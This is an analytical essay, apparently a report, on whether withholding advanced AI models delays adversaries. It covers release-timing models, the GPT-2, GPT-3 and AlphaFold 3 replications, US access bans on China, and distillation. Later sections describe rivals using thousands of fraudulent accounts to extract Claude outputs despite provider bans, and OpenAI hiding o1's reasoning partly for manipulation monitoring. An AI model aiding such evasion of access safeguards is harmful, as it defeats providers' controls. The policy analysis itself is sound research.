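For adversaries this is 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09. For defenders it is 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. Anyone who had the model from the first day would score 1/0.35, or about 2.86. Withholding reduces adversaries' possible access by about 27% and defenders' by about 33%. Under this formula, whenever adversaries have the higher rate, they also have the higher score under restriction, whatever the discount rate.

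A government might care more about who has the capability on a particular date. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release would give the capability to everyone who still lacked it, so it would add q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability, where q is how useful the model is to that group. The table gives the results after one year. The last column uses Commey's baseline values for usefulness, 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders.

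| Group | Chance of a substitute within a year | Added by release, if equally useful to all | Added by release, with Commey's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Opportunistic adversaries | Close to 0% | Close to 1.00 | No separate value |

Release adds slightly more for defenders than for sophisticated adversaries, but which group gains more depends on the date and on how quickly each group finds substitutes. With the usefulness values in the last column, release adds more for the adversaries at any point in roughly the first seven months. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at only 0.2, release would add 3.7 times as much for the adversaries as for the defenders.

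Opportunistic adversaries stand to gain the most, because hardly any of them would have found a substitute. They may not do the most harm, however, since a unit of capability may do much less damage in their hands than in a state agency's. To compare the groups, Commey multiplies each group's gain by the harm or protection it would produce per unit of capability, but nobody has good numbers for that second factor.

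### When a head start works

A defender-first window protects a system only if its defenders finish their work before two other things happen: an adversary gets a substitute, or the laboratory publishes. Commey writes μ for the rate at which selected defenders turn access into working protection, and τ for the length of the window in years. The chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

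Here λ is the adversaries' rate. The fraction is the chance that the defenders finish before the adversaries if both have unlimited time. The bracketed term is the chance that one of them finishes before the window closes.

In Commey's example, the window lasts a year, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (λ = 4). The chance of success is 11%, and even an endless window would barely raise it. His baseline values favor defenders much more. Defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5), adversaries need just over a year, and a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. If adversaries instead needed six months on average, which is within the range of lags measured for open-weight models, the chance would drop to about 55%.

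A laboratory can easily announce a longer window, but it has less influence over how fast defenders work. Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI makes it easy to produce reports of possible flaws, while people still have to check the reports, review the patches and ship them. The problem is worst in open-source software, where a small group of maintainers can receive reports as fast as AI produces them, with no added staff or money. Early access to a better model may help defenders find more flaws but barely raise μ, and money for maintainers might raise it more.

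The formula also describes only one typical deployment. A defender-first window can work for a large cloud company but not for a hospital whose software supplier the laboratory never invited. Commey accounts for this separately, through the share of defenders each policy reaches. In his baseline, a defender-first window reaches 48% of the defenders that open weights would reach, and controlled access reaches 18%.

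### Which policy comes out ahead

To rank the policies, Commey adds up the benefits over time, then subtracts the harm from misuse and a one-off penalty for losses from being unable to recall published weights. Harm grows more than proportionally as adversaries' lead over defenders widens. With the baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years ranks first, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Commey warns against reading this length as advice, partly because it is close to the two-year maximum he set.

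He repeated the calculation with 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, including the arrival rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness. The table gives the share of combinations in which each policy was best, first for his reference ranges and then for wider ones. The welfare scores have arbitrary units, so only the differences between them are meaningful.

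| Policy | Welfare with baseline values | Best policy, reference ranges | Best policy, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Safeguarded release won at about 893 of the 2,048 points, or 43.6%, but that share isn't the probability that it is the right policy. Commey spread the points evenly across ranges that he chose, so a world with very little misuse counts as much as one with a great deal, and he has no evidence that the two are equally likely. Narrowing the ranges alone cut controlled access's share of wins from 32.3% to 7.7%. Some wins were also very small, and 118 of the 642 points where the defender-first window won were nearly ties.

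Comparisons within the reference ranges are more informative than the totals. Controlled access was the better option at 25.3% of points in the quarter with the slowest adversaries and at 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest. Opportunistic misuse had a larger effect, with controlled access better at 2.5% of points where misuse was lowest and at 38.2% where it was highest. The wider benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, also mattered more than the adversaries' speed. So even in a model built to study delay, knowing whom a restriction delays often isn't enough to decide whether to impose it.

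### What could overturn the result

Nobody has measured the arrival rates, and the lags in benchmark scores don't measure them either. Commey lists six missing quantities, including how long sophisticated adversaries take to get a substitute by any route, how long defenders take to turn access into protection, and how often providers block legitimate security work. His claim that adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders is plausible for intelligence agencies, but less obvious for an ordinary ransomware gang compared with a large bank.

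Commey also assumes that defenders and adversaries find substitutes independently. This is often wrong for open-weight models, because a release by Z.ai or Moonshot reaches everyone on the same day. If both groups waited for that release, withholding would give neither an advantage. One group could get ahead only through theft or another private route, or by being better able to run and apply the model. When Commey added delays between publication and effective use, immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only if defenders put the published model to use sooner than adversaries did.

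At a constant rate of 0.95 a year, adversaries have an 8% chance of obtaining a substitute in the first month. That could be reasonable for theft, which might happen on any day, but it is too high for a rival that has to train a new model first. Where training is the main route to a substitute, Commey's formula therefore makes a short head start look less useful than it would be.

The equations treat access as all or nothing, but real substitutes are usually partial. GLM-5.2 lagged less on AISI's short hacking tasks than in AISI's simulated networks, so it could be an adequate substitute for finding flaws but a poor one for a long intrusion. Hosted access can also be partial. In July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse evidence from an attack for Hugging Face's investigators.

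The most serious objections concern low-skill misuse and irreversible harm. If enough people would misuse an easily available model, or if releasing it carries a large enough risk of permanent damage, controlled access remains better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. Commey acknowledges this. He sets the baseline for irreversible harm at 0.38 for safeguarded open weights and zero for controlled access, but both numbers are assumptions. Someone who thinks a model could help an amateur cause a catastrophe would choose a far higher number for open weights, and nothing in the formulas for delay would justify a lower one.

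Safeguards matter for the same reason. In Commey's equations they do nothing against sophisticated adversaries, but his baseline assumes that they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse while making defenders' work 13% less effective. This is why safeguarded release does much better than minimally restricted release in his model.

His argument is strongest where an adversary already has an equivalent model. Withholding can't take that model away but can still deprive defenders of a useful tool, so its supporters have to justify it by the other misuse and lasting damage it prevents. A laboratory may not weigh these benefits and harms fairly, since controlled access protects its revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer.

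### A model that favours a head start

Landolt and colleagues, who reach a more definite conclusion, model release as a game in which the laboratory moves first and chooses how long to keep a new AI model from attackers. A defender and an attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. In each round, a player tries one step and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model it has. The attacker can also work backwards from a published patch to find the flaw it repairs.

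Their estimates for Claude Mythos Preview show why they favour a head start. With that model, an attacker has a 31% chance each week of finding a flaw and then a 26% chance each week of turning it into an exploit, so the two steps take about seven weeks on average (1/0.31 + 1/0.26). A defender with the same model needs about ten weeks to find the flaw and write, test and ship a patch, and users then take about nine more weeks to install it. An attacker with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs almost twelve weeks for the two steps, so a defender with Mythos Preview usually ships the patch first.

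Giving both sides a better model does little for the defender. When Landolt and colleagues moved both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 per round and the defender's losses hardly changed. Keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 instead cut those losses by more than a quarter. The best window for Mythos Preview was 24 rounds, or about 168 days, with two flaws, and half as long with one. The length also depends on what delay costs the laboratory, which Landolt and colleagues had to assume.

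A head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of their simulations, depending on which models they compared. These percentages warrant as much caution as Commey's. The simulations took their success rates from five simulated security experts and varied the rates by about as much as those five disagreed, but all five ran on GPT-5.1 and may well share the same mistakes.

The main difference from Commey is that the attacker in this game can't get a substitute. Nobody steals or distils the new model, and no rival publishes an equivalent before the window closes. This may be roughly true for an attacker who waits for an open-weight release, since 168 days falls within AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months. It is doubtful for an attacker who has other ways to get a substitute. At Commey's illustrative rate, a sophisticated adversary would have about a 35% chance of finding one within those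 168 days, or about 60% if the average wait were six months. The game also has a single defender who gets the model at once and can see the attacker's progress, an advantage that real defenders don't have.

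## GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 3: withheld models that others rebuilt

Outsiders built their own substitutes for three well-known withheld models. They took about six months to match OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, two years to match GPT-3, and four months to come close to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 in 2024. Landolt and colleagues, however, assume that nobody gets a substitute for a withheld model during the head start.

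### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on 14 February 2019. It published a version less than a tenth of that size and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

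In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and watching what people did with each. It released the weights of the largest version on 5 November, which by Commey's count was 264 days after the announcement. By then, several other groups had trained similar models.

| Date in 2019 | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI | Published GPT-2 with 124 million weights |
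| May | OpenAI | Published the version with 355 million |
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Published training code and smaller versions of Grover, a similar model |
| June | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | Announced a 1.5-billion-weight copy, then withheld it |
| 20 August | OpenAI | Published the version with 774 million |
| 22 August | Two students at Brown University | Published OpenGPT-2, with 1.5 billion |
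| September | Salesforce | Published CTRL, with 1.6 billion |
| 5 November | OpenAI | Published the full GPT-2 |

Leahy was an undergraduate who had never worked with this type of model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that he spent 200 hours on the project, using free computing from Google. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but his copy was much worse. In his *Addendum* he reported that its perplexity on one test, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. He blamed differences in his training setup. OpenAI's paper had left out some of the settings, so he had to guess them.

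Two months later the Brown students got much closer to the full GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they adapted Grover's published code and kept most of its settings. One training run cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, and neither student had worked on language models before. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane judged the result slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the next size down. Withholding details slowed people trying to rebuild OpenAI's model, but only until another laboratory published a method that worked.

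Anyone could therefore download a near-equivalent after 189 days, 75 days before OpenAI released its own model. The wait might have been shorter if every group able to publish a copy had done so. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 held back their larger models out of respect for OpenAI's schedule. Nvidia published code for training a model five times the size of GPT-2 but withheld the weights, which an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane points out that companies have internal reviews and public relations staff, which makes their cooperation easier to secure than that of scattered academics.

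Leahy had planned to publish on 1 July, and a call with OpenAI's policy head, Jack Clark, didn't fully change his mind. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then persuaded him to hold back, arguing that GPT-2 itself mattered less than establishing a habit of caution before more dangerous models arrived. The Brown students had no such conversation. They had emailed GPT-2's developers with technical questions and received no reply.

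Google had a commercial reason to help people rebuild withheld models. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted researchers to publish work that used its AI chips, and that it asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. So the six months reflect both the difficulty of the task and the help that OpenAI's rivals gave. A competitor today has much less reason to give that help.

### What OpenAI learned about misuse

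When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse. Staff watched forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and it had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage of its own announcement had prompted much of this talk.

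Outside partners tested what GPT-2 could do. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the version with 774 million weights 6.72 and the one with 355 million 6.07. OpenAI cited the small gain from the 774-million version to the full model as a reason for releasing it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

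The lack of observed misuse could mean that withholding worked, or that GPT-2 wasn't much use to people who wanted to cause harm. The second explanation is more likely, at least for amateurs, because OpenGPT-2 had been available since August and OpenAI had still seen no serious misuse by November. There is little evidence either way for governments, because OpenAI knew that several had experimented with GPT-2 but couldn't monitor what they did. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skill, which is close to Shevlane and Dafoe's later idea of a "Goldilocks zone".

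Clark has since compared the decision to a market trade that gets the direction right but the timing wrong. Willison noted in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $20 by then.

### GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, in May 2020. It began selling hosted access in June and set no date for releasing the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the weights: the sales would pay for its research, few organisations could run such a large model anyway, and hosting GPT-3 would make it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before the customer could launch it.

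Four projects tried to provide a similar model whose weights outsiders could obtain.

| Model | Developer | Released | Months after GPT-3 | How close it came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | EleutherAI, a volunteer collective | June 2021 | 12 | Similar to a small version of GPT-3, well below the full one |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 23 | Comparable |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international collaboration | July 2022 | 25 | Same size, but weaker on English tests |
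| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | August 2022 | 26 | Slightly better on some tests |

Leahy and others had founded EleutherAI in 2020 to build an open GPT-3. Its GPT-J model, again trained on free Google computing, had only 6 billion weights. The larger GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022, but EleutherAI had used only about a third as much computing as OpenAI, and the model still fell short of GPT-3.

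Meta made the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained in *OPT* that models available only through APIs were difficult to study. But Meta offered the full OPT-175B only to researchers who applied for it, though hundreds to thousands of them could probably have obtained it. BLOOM was the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download. BigScience, which wanted an open model that worked in many languages, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer.

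GLM-130B works in Chinese and English. Its developers, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), reported that it scored 0.9 percentage points above GPT-3 and 12.7 above BLOOM on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accounts differ on whether people needed approval to download it. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, later made GLM-5.3.

These projects matched the GPT-3 of 2020, but OpenAI kept improving its models. In January 2022 it made versions trained to follow instructions the default in its API, and customers much preferred them. Someone who switched to OPT-175B that May would have got a model as good as one OpenAI had already replaced. Meta went further in February 2023 with the models in *LLaMA* (2023), some of which could run on a single chip.

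### Why GPT-3 took two years

The best account of the delay is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study of nine models similar to GPT-3. It concludes that the cost of computing was the main obstacle to building such models, followed by a shortage of people who could train them. The table shows its estimates.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
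| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost estimate for GPT-3's final run has a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $33 million. Much of the drop in cost came from better hardware. Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI used. Energy use for training also fell, from 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3 to 433 for BLOOM and 324 for OPT-175B, according to *BLOOM* (2022). A group that couldn't afford to copy GPT-3 in 2020 could sometimes do so just by waiting two years.

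The wait was much shorter for a rich laboratory. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. It did not disclose Gopher for about a year and never published the weights. Selected researchers got comparable capability 23 months after the paper, and the public could download a model of GPT-3's size after 25. OpenAI's decision made a large difference to people who needed the weights, although Gopher's date alone would suggest it achieved little.

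### AlphaFold 3, 2024

Commercial interest was a clearer motive for withholding AlphaFold 3 than fear of misuse. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, described the model in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. It predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drugs. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explained the design and training at length in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* and included pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, but they published neither the working code nor the weights.

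Scientists could use the model through a free website, AlphaFold Server, but only for non-commercial research. At launch the site allowed ten predictions a day and offered only a short list of common small molecules, so researchers couldn't test how a new drug candidate would bind to a protein. A drug company would most want to know that. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, said the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery.

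Hundreds of scientists signed a letter to *Nature* protesting that nobody could check or build on AlphaFold 3's results without the code. Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's organisers, had reviewed the paper for the journal and asked for the code, but did not get it. Days later, DeepMind promised to release the model to academics within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024, 187 days after publication. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but academics had to apply for the weights, and the terms barred them from training a similar model on AlphaFold 3's predictions.

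At least three other developers had released their own versions by then, and a fourth followed later that month.

| Model | Developer | Country | Released in 2024 | Accuracy in the developer's tests | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | China | August | Close to AlphaFold 3 | Non-commercial |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | US | September | 77% on PoseBusters, against 76% for AlphaFold 3 | Non-commercial at first, later any use |
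| Protenix | ByteDance | China | By early November | Similar to AlphaFold 3 | Non-commercial at first, later any use |
| Boltz-1 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | US | November | Similar to AlphaFold 3 | Any use |

PoseBusters measures how often a model places a small molecule within two ångströms of its true position on a protein. A one-point difference between models on this benchmark means little. In 2025 Škrinjar and colleagues independently tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, and all four did much worse on molecules and binding sites unlike those in their training data. The models had learned from the same public structures, so the rebuilt ones were good substitutes for AlphaFold 3 but were unreliable in similar cases.

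Academics had a downloadable substitute in under four months. Drug companies, whose access DeepMind had the strongest commercial reason to limit, waited longer because the early substitutes also had non-commercial licences. From September, they could use Chai-1 on Chai Discovery's website. About six months after the *Nature* paper, they could run and modify a model of this quality, Boltz-1, on their own computers. The restriction delayed them by half a year at most, and it gave two American and two Chinese groups a reason to supply alternatives.

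### What helps and hinders a rebuilder

OpenAI and DeepMind withheld weights and training code in all three cases but published most of the method, which greatly helped the teams that rebuilt the models. Baidu and the others could follow AlphaFold 3's pseudocode and reuse open versions of its predecessor, AlphaFold 2. Training code matters less to an experienced team. By one rough estimate, publishing GPT-3's training code would have saved Meta about two weeks and EleutherAI about two months on GPT-NeoX-20B.

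Other developers also learn from a demonstration what is worth building. DeepMind and Google already had the staff, data and computing to train something like GPT-3. Rethink Priorities concludes that they mainly lacked the insight that it would be so useful. It estimates that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers, another developer would have taken about six months (range 1–18) to make the same discovery. A strong laboratory may need little more than a demonstration to build a similar model. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though OpenAI had revealed little about how it trained that model.

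Developers also need a reason to rebuild a model, and withholding it can give them one. Rethink Priorities' study found that publicity about GPT-3 sped up the development of similar models more than any other factor, ahead of donated computing and open-source training tools. Leahy told Shevlane that if you "make something off limits, you make it more enticing". But not every similar model can be credited to the restriction. Salesforce wanted a language model that users could steer, and might well have built CTRL even if OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full from the start. The restriction more clearly motivated OPT-175B and the rebuilt versions of AlphaFold 3, whose developers set out to provide what the original developers had withheld.

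Computing costs explain much of the difference in how long others took to rebuild these models. The final training run for OPT-175B cost about 34 times as much as a run of OpenGPT-2, even on newer chips. AlphaFold 3 needed far less computing than a leading language model of 2024, and companies the size of Baidu and ByteDance could easily afford it. These costs fall every year, so a restriction that relies only on them weakens over time. It lasts longer if the original developer keeps improving its model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

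Training data was easier to get than one might expect. Grover's developer thought Leahy had used too little data, but the Brown students collected enough from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and published the collection. Gathering the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost roughly $660,000, about a thirtieth of a typical project's computing bill. AlphaFold 3 was trained mostly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists have filled since the 1970s. All three models would have been harder to copy if they had been trained on private data.

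### Protein models since 2024

Open developers soon went beyond AlphaFold 3. In June 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the drug company Recursion released Boltz-2, which also predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. AlphaFold 3 doesn't predict binding strength, which matters a great deal for choosing drug candidates. Boltz-2's licence allows commercial use.

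Other developers became more secretive as the models grew more valuable. Chai Discovery had published Chai-1 but withheld the weights of its successor, Chai-2, which designs antibodies. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a closed system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine. In the company's own tests, it was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult set of proteins and small molecules unlike those in the training data, and much more accurate than Boltz-2 at predicting how antibodies bind.

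Isomorphic published these results without the method, so outsiders can't verify them. Anyone who wants to rebuild the system knows what it is supposed to achieve but has no pseudocode to follow. They may also lack the training data, if Isomorphic used private results from its own laboratories or its partners.

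## American bans on users in China, and training on model outputs

The teams that rebuilt GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3 learned mostly from published papers. A developer can also learn from a closed model's answers if it collects enough of them, which is one reason American companies bar customers in China. Chinese developers have still kept releasing better models, and their American rivals accuse them of training on such answers without permission.

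### The restrictions of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI never opened its services to China, and China's government blocks ChatGPT. Chinese developers could still reach the API, and in 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that some start-ups were building apps on it. That June, OpenAI told these users by email that it would block API traffic from unsupported regions starting 9 July. OpenAI gave no specific reason, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

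The block left a large gap. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, said that eligible customers in China would keep their access to those models.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models to most countries. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Llama 3.1 405B, the biggest open-weight model of the time, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵, less than half the threshold.

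The rule exempted published weights of any size, because the Bureau judged that the benefits of letting developers publish them "currently outweigh the risks". The Bureau also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, reasoning that nobody would divert a model when a better one was free. Each advance in open-weight models would therefore have left fewer closed models under control. The rule didn't cover ordinary hosted access, because a customer who sends questions to a server in America never receives the weights.

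The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so there is no evidence of what it would have achieved. The rule also capped many countries' supply of AI chips. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) gives the quick reversal as one reason for developing countries to doubt the United States as a supplier.

Anthropic's September 2025 ban went further than OpenAI's block. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could still reach OpenAI from a permitted address, but Anthropic's terms now exclude it. Anthropic says it bars use in China because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

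### What Chinese developers did next

Chinese companies began trying to win over OpenAI's customers within days of the June 2024 email. The table's sources are TechNode (2024), Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* and Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China*.

| Company | Offer in June and July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 150 million free tokens |
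| Tencent | 100 million free tokens for new users |
| Baidu | 50 million free tokens, plus as many as the customer had been using at OpenAI |
| Alibaba | 22 million free tokens and help with moving |
| 01.AI | A replacement service at half price |

Nearly ten developers, including Moonshot, made offers of this kind, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*. They were all selling hosted access, and some of the models were closed, so the first substitute for a closed American model was often a closed Chinese one. The substitute was probably weaker too, since Chinese open-weight models had only just caught up with the GPT-4 of March 2023, and OpenAI had since released GPT-4o. Zhipu nevertheless told developers that its GLM model matched OpenAI's whole range, Daily Sabah (2024) reported.

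The block clearly caused the offers, but it is much harder to argue that it caused the growth of Chinese AI. China already had more than a hundred large models by then, and Alibaba had launched its first in April 2023. Prices were already falling. In May 2024, a month before OpenAI's email, DeepSeek released its cheap V2 model. Alibaba then cut the price of one model by 97%, and Baidu made two of its models free.

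The timing of the open-weight releases supports the same conclusion. Chinese developers took the lead among open-weight models around July 2024, the month of the block, but models take long enough to build that any released that summer were already in training before OpenAI sent its email.

Much the same happened after Anthropic's ban. Moonshot published an improved Kimi K2 on 5 September 2025, within about a day of the announcement, so it must have trained the model beforehand. DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than half on 29 September, and Z.ai released GLM-4.6 a day later. In October MiniMax, another Chinese developer, advertised its M2 model at 8% of the price of Claude Sonnet. The ban might have contributed to the later releases and price cuts, but these companies had been competing with Claude for programmers' business all year.

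Chinese models also gained users who had never lost access to American ones, including OpenRouter's customers around the world. Lower prices can explain those gains, but a ban on users in China can't. The bans probably led some Chinese customers to switch to Chinese suppliers sooner than price alone would have. A better test would compare companies that lost OpenAI's API with similar ones that kept it through Microsoft, but nobody seems to have published one.

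### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer first chooses the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty software, and assembles thousands of tasks that call for it. It sends these to the teacher model and stores the answers. Then it discards the bad ones. This is easy for software, because the developer can run the code, and harder for essays. Finally it fine-tunes the student model to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, adjusting the weights to reduce:

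loss = −Σ log p(next token of the teacher's answer | the task and the answer so far)

Here p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.1, the token adds 2.3 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.1.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Where no automatic test exists, a stronger "teacher" model can supply the score.

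Final answers alone teach a student model little. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, while the working runs to thousands of tokens. This mattered when OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, because o1 writes out long reasoning before it answers and OpenAI showed customers only a summary. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, cited competitive advantage, user experience and safety monitoring as reasons. For monitoring, OpenAI wanted to check the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it didn't want to train that reasoning to be presentable and preferred not to show it unpolished.

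Anthropic has since measured how much hiding a model's reasoning limits what other models can learn from it. It trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. According to 许's Chinese news report, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, the first student scored 80.4% and the second 71.8%. The second failed about 44% more of the problems, so replacing the full reasoning with summaries gives some protection. But its score also suggests that a developer can do well with the summaries alone. The two scores don't measure how much either student gained from Claude, which depends on its score before training.

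### DeepSeek-R1 and what its developers say

DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview, and it performed about as well as the full o1. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 79.2%. Because OpenAI had hidden how o1 reasoned, many people wondered where DeepSeek had got R1's reasoning.

DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), credits reinforcement learning. The company started with the base version of its V3 model and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of solutions. A correct one earned a reward, and the training compared every solution with the rest of its group:

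advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four out of sixteen solutions are correct, and each correct one gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, without a teacher writing any of the reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, and its solutions grew longer as it learned to check its own work.

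R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in more stages. It fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand readable worked examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples and added 200,000 examples of other tasks. It then fine-tuned the base model on all of them and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

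The paper also compares two ways of improving a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on R1's 800,000 examples. For a small model, learning from a stronger model's outputs was much more effective than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek added that getting beyond the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

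OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek told reviewers at *Nature*, which published a revised version of its R1 paper that September, that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's models. It conceded that V3's training data, collected from ordinary web pages and e-books, included many answers from OpenAI's models that other people had posted online. DeepSeek has more reason than anyone to deny deliberate copying, but its central claim has held up reasonably well, since other groups have got large gains from reinforcement learning on open models without a teacher's reasoning.

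R1 also weakened the protection OpenAI had gained by hiding o1's reasoning. DeepSeek let users read R1's reasoning in full, published the weights, and allowed anyone to distil the model. From January 2025, a developer who wanted examples of long reasoning could get them free and with permission.

### The accusations of 2026

The accusations grew much larger in 2026, and most of the numbers come from Anthropic. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it wrote to two US senators accusing Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*), and in September it published a higher figure (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*).

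| Accused company | Period, or date of the accusation | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Part of the 24,000 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Part of the 24,000 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million |

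The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the figures can't be added. Traffic appears to have grown, from about 640,000 exchanges a day in the first period to 1.6 million in the second.

Anthropic said it had linked the February campaigns to the three companies with high confidence, partly because details of the requests matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which is fairly good evidence that the newest closed models are useful to a rival.

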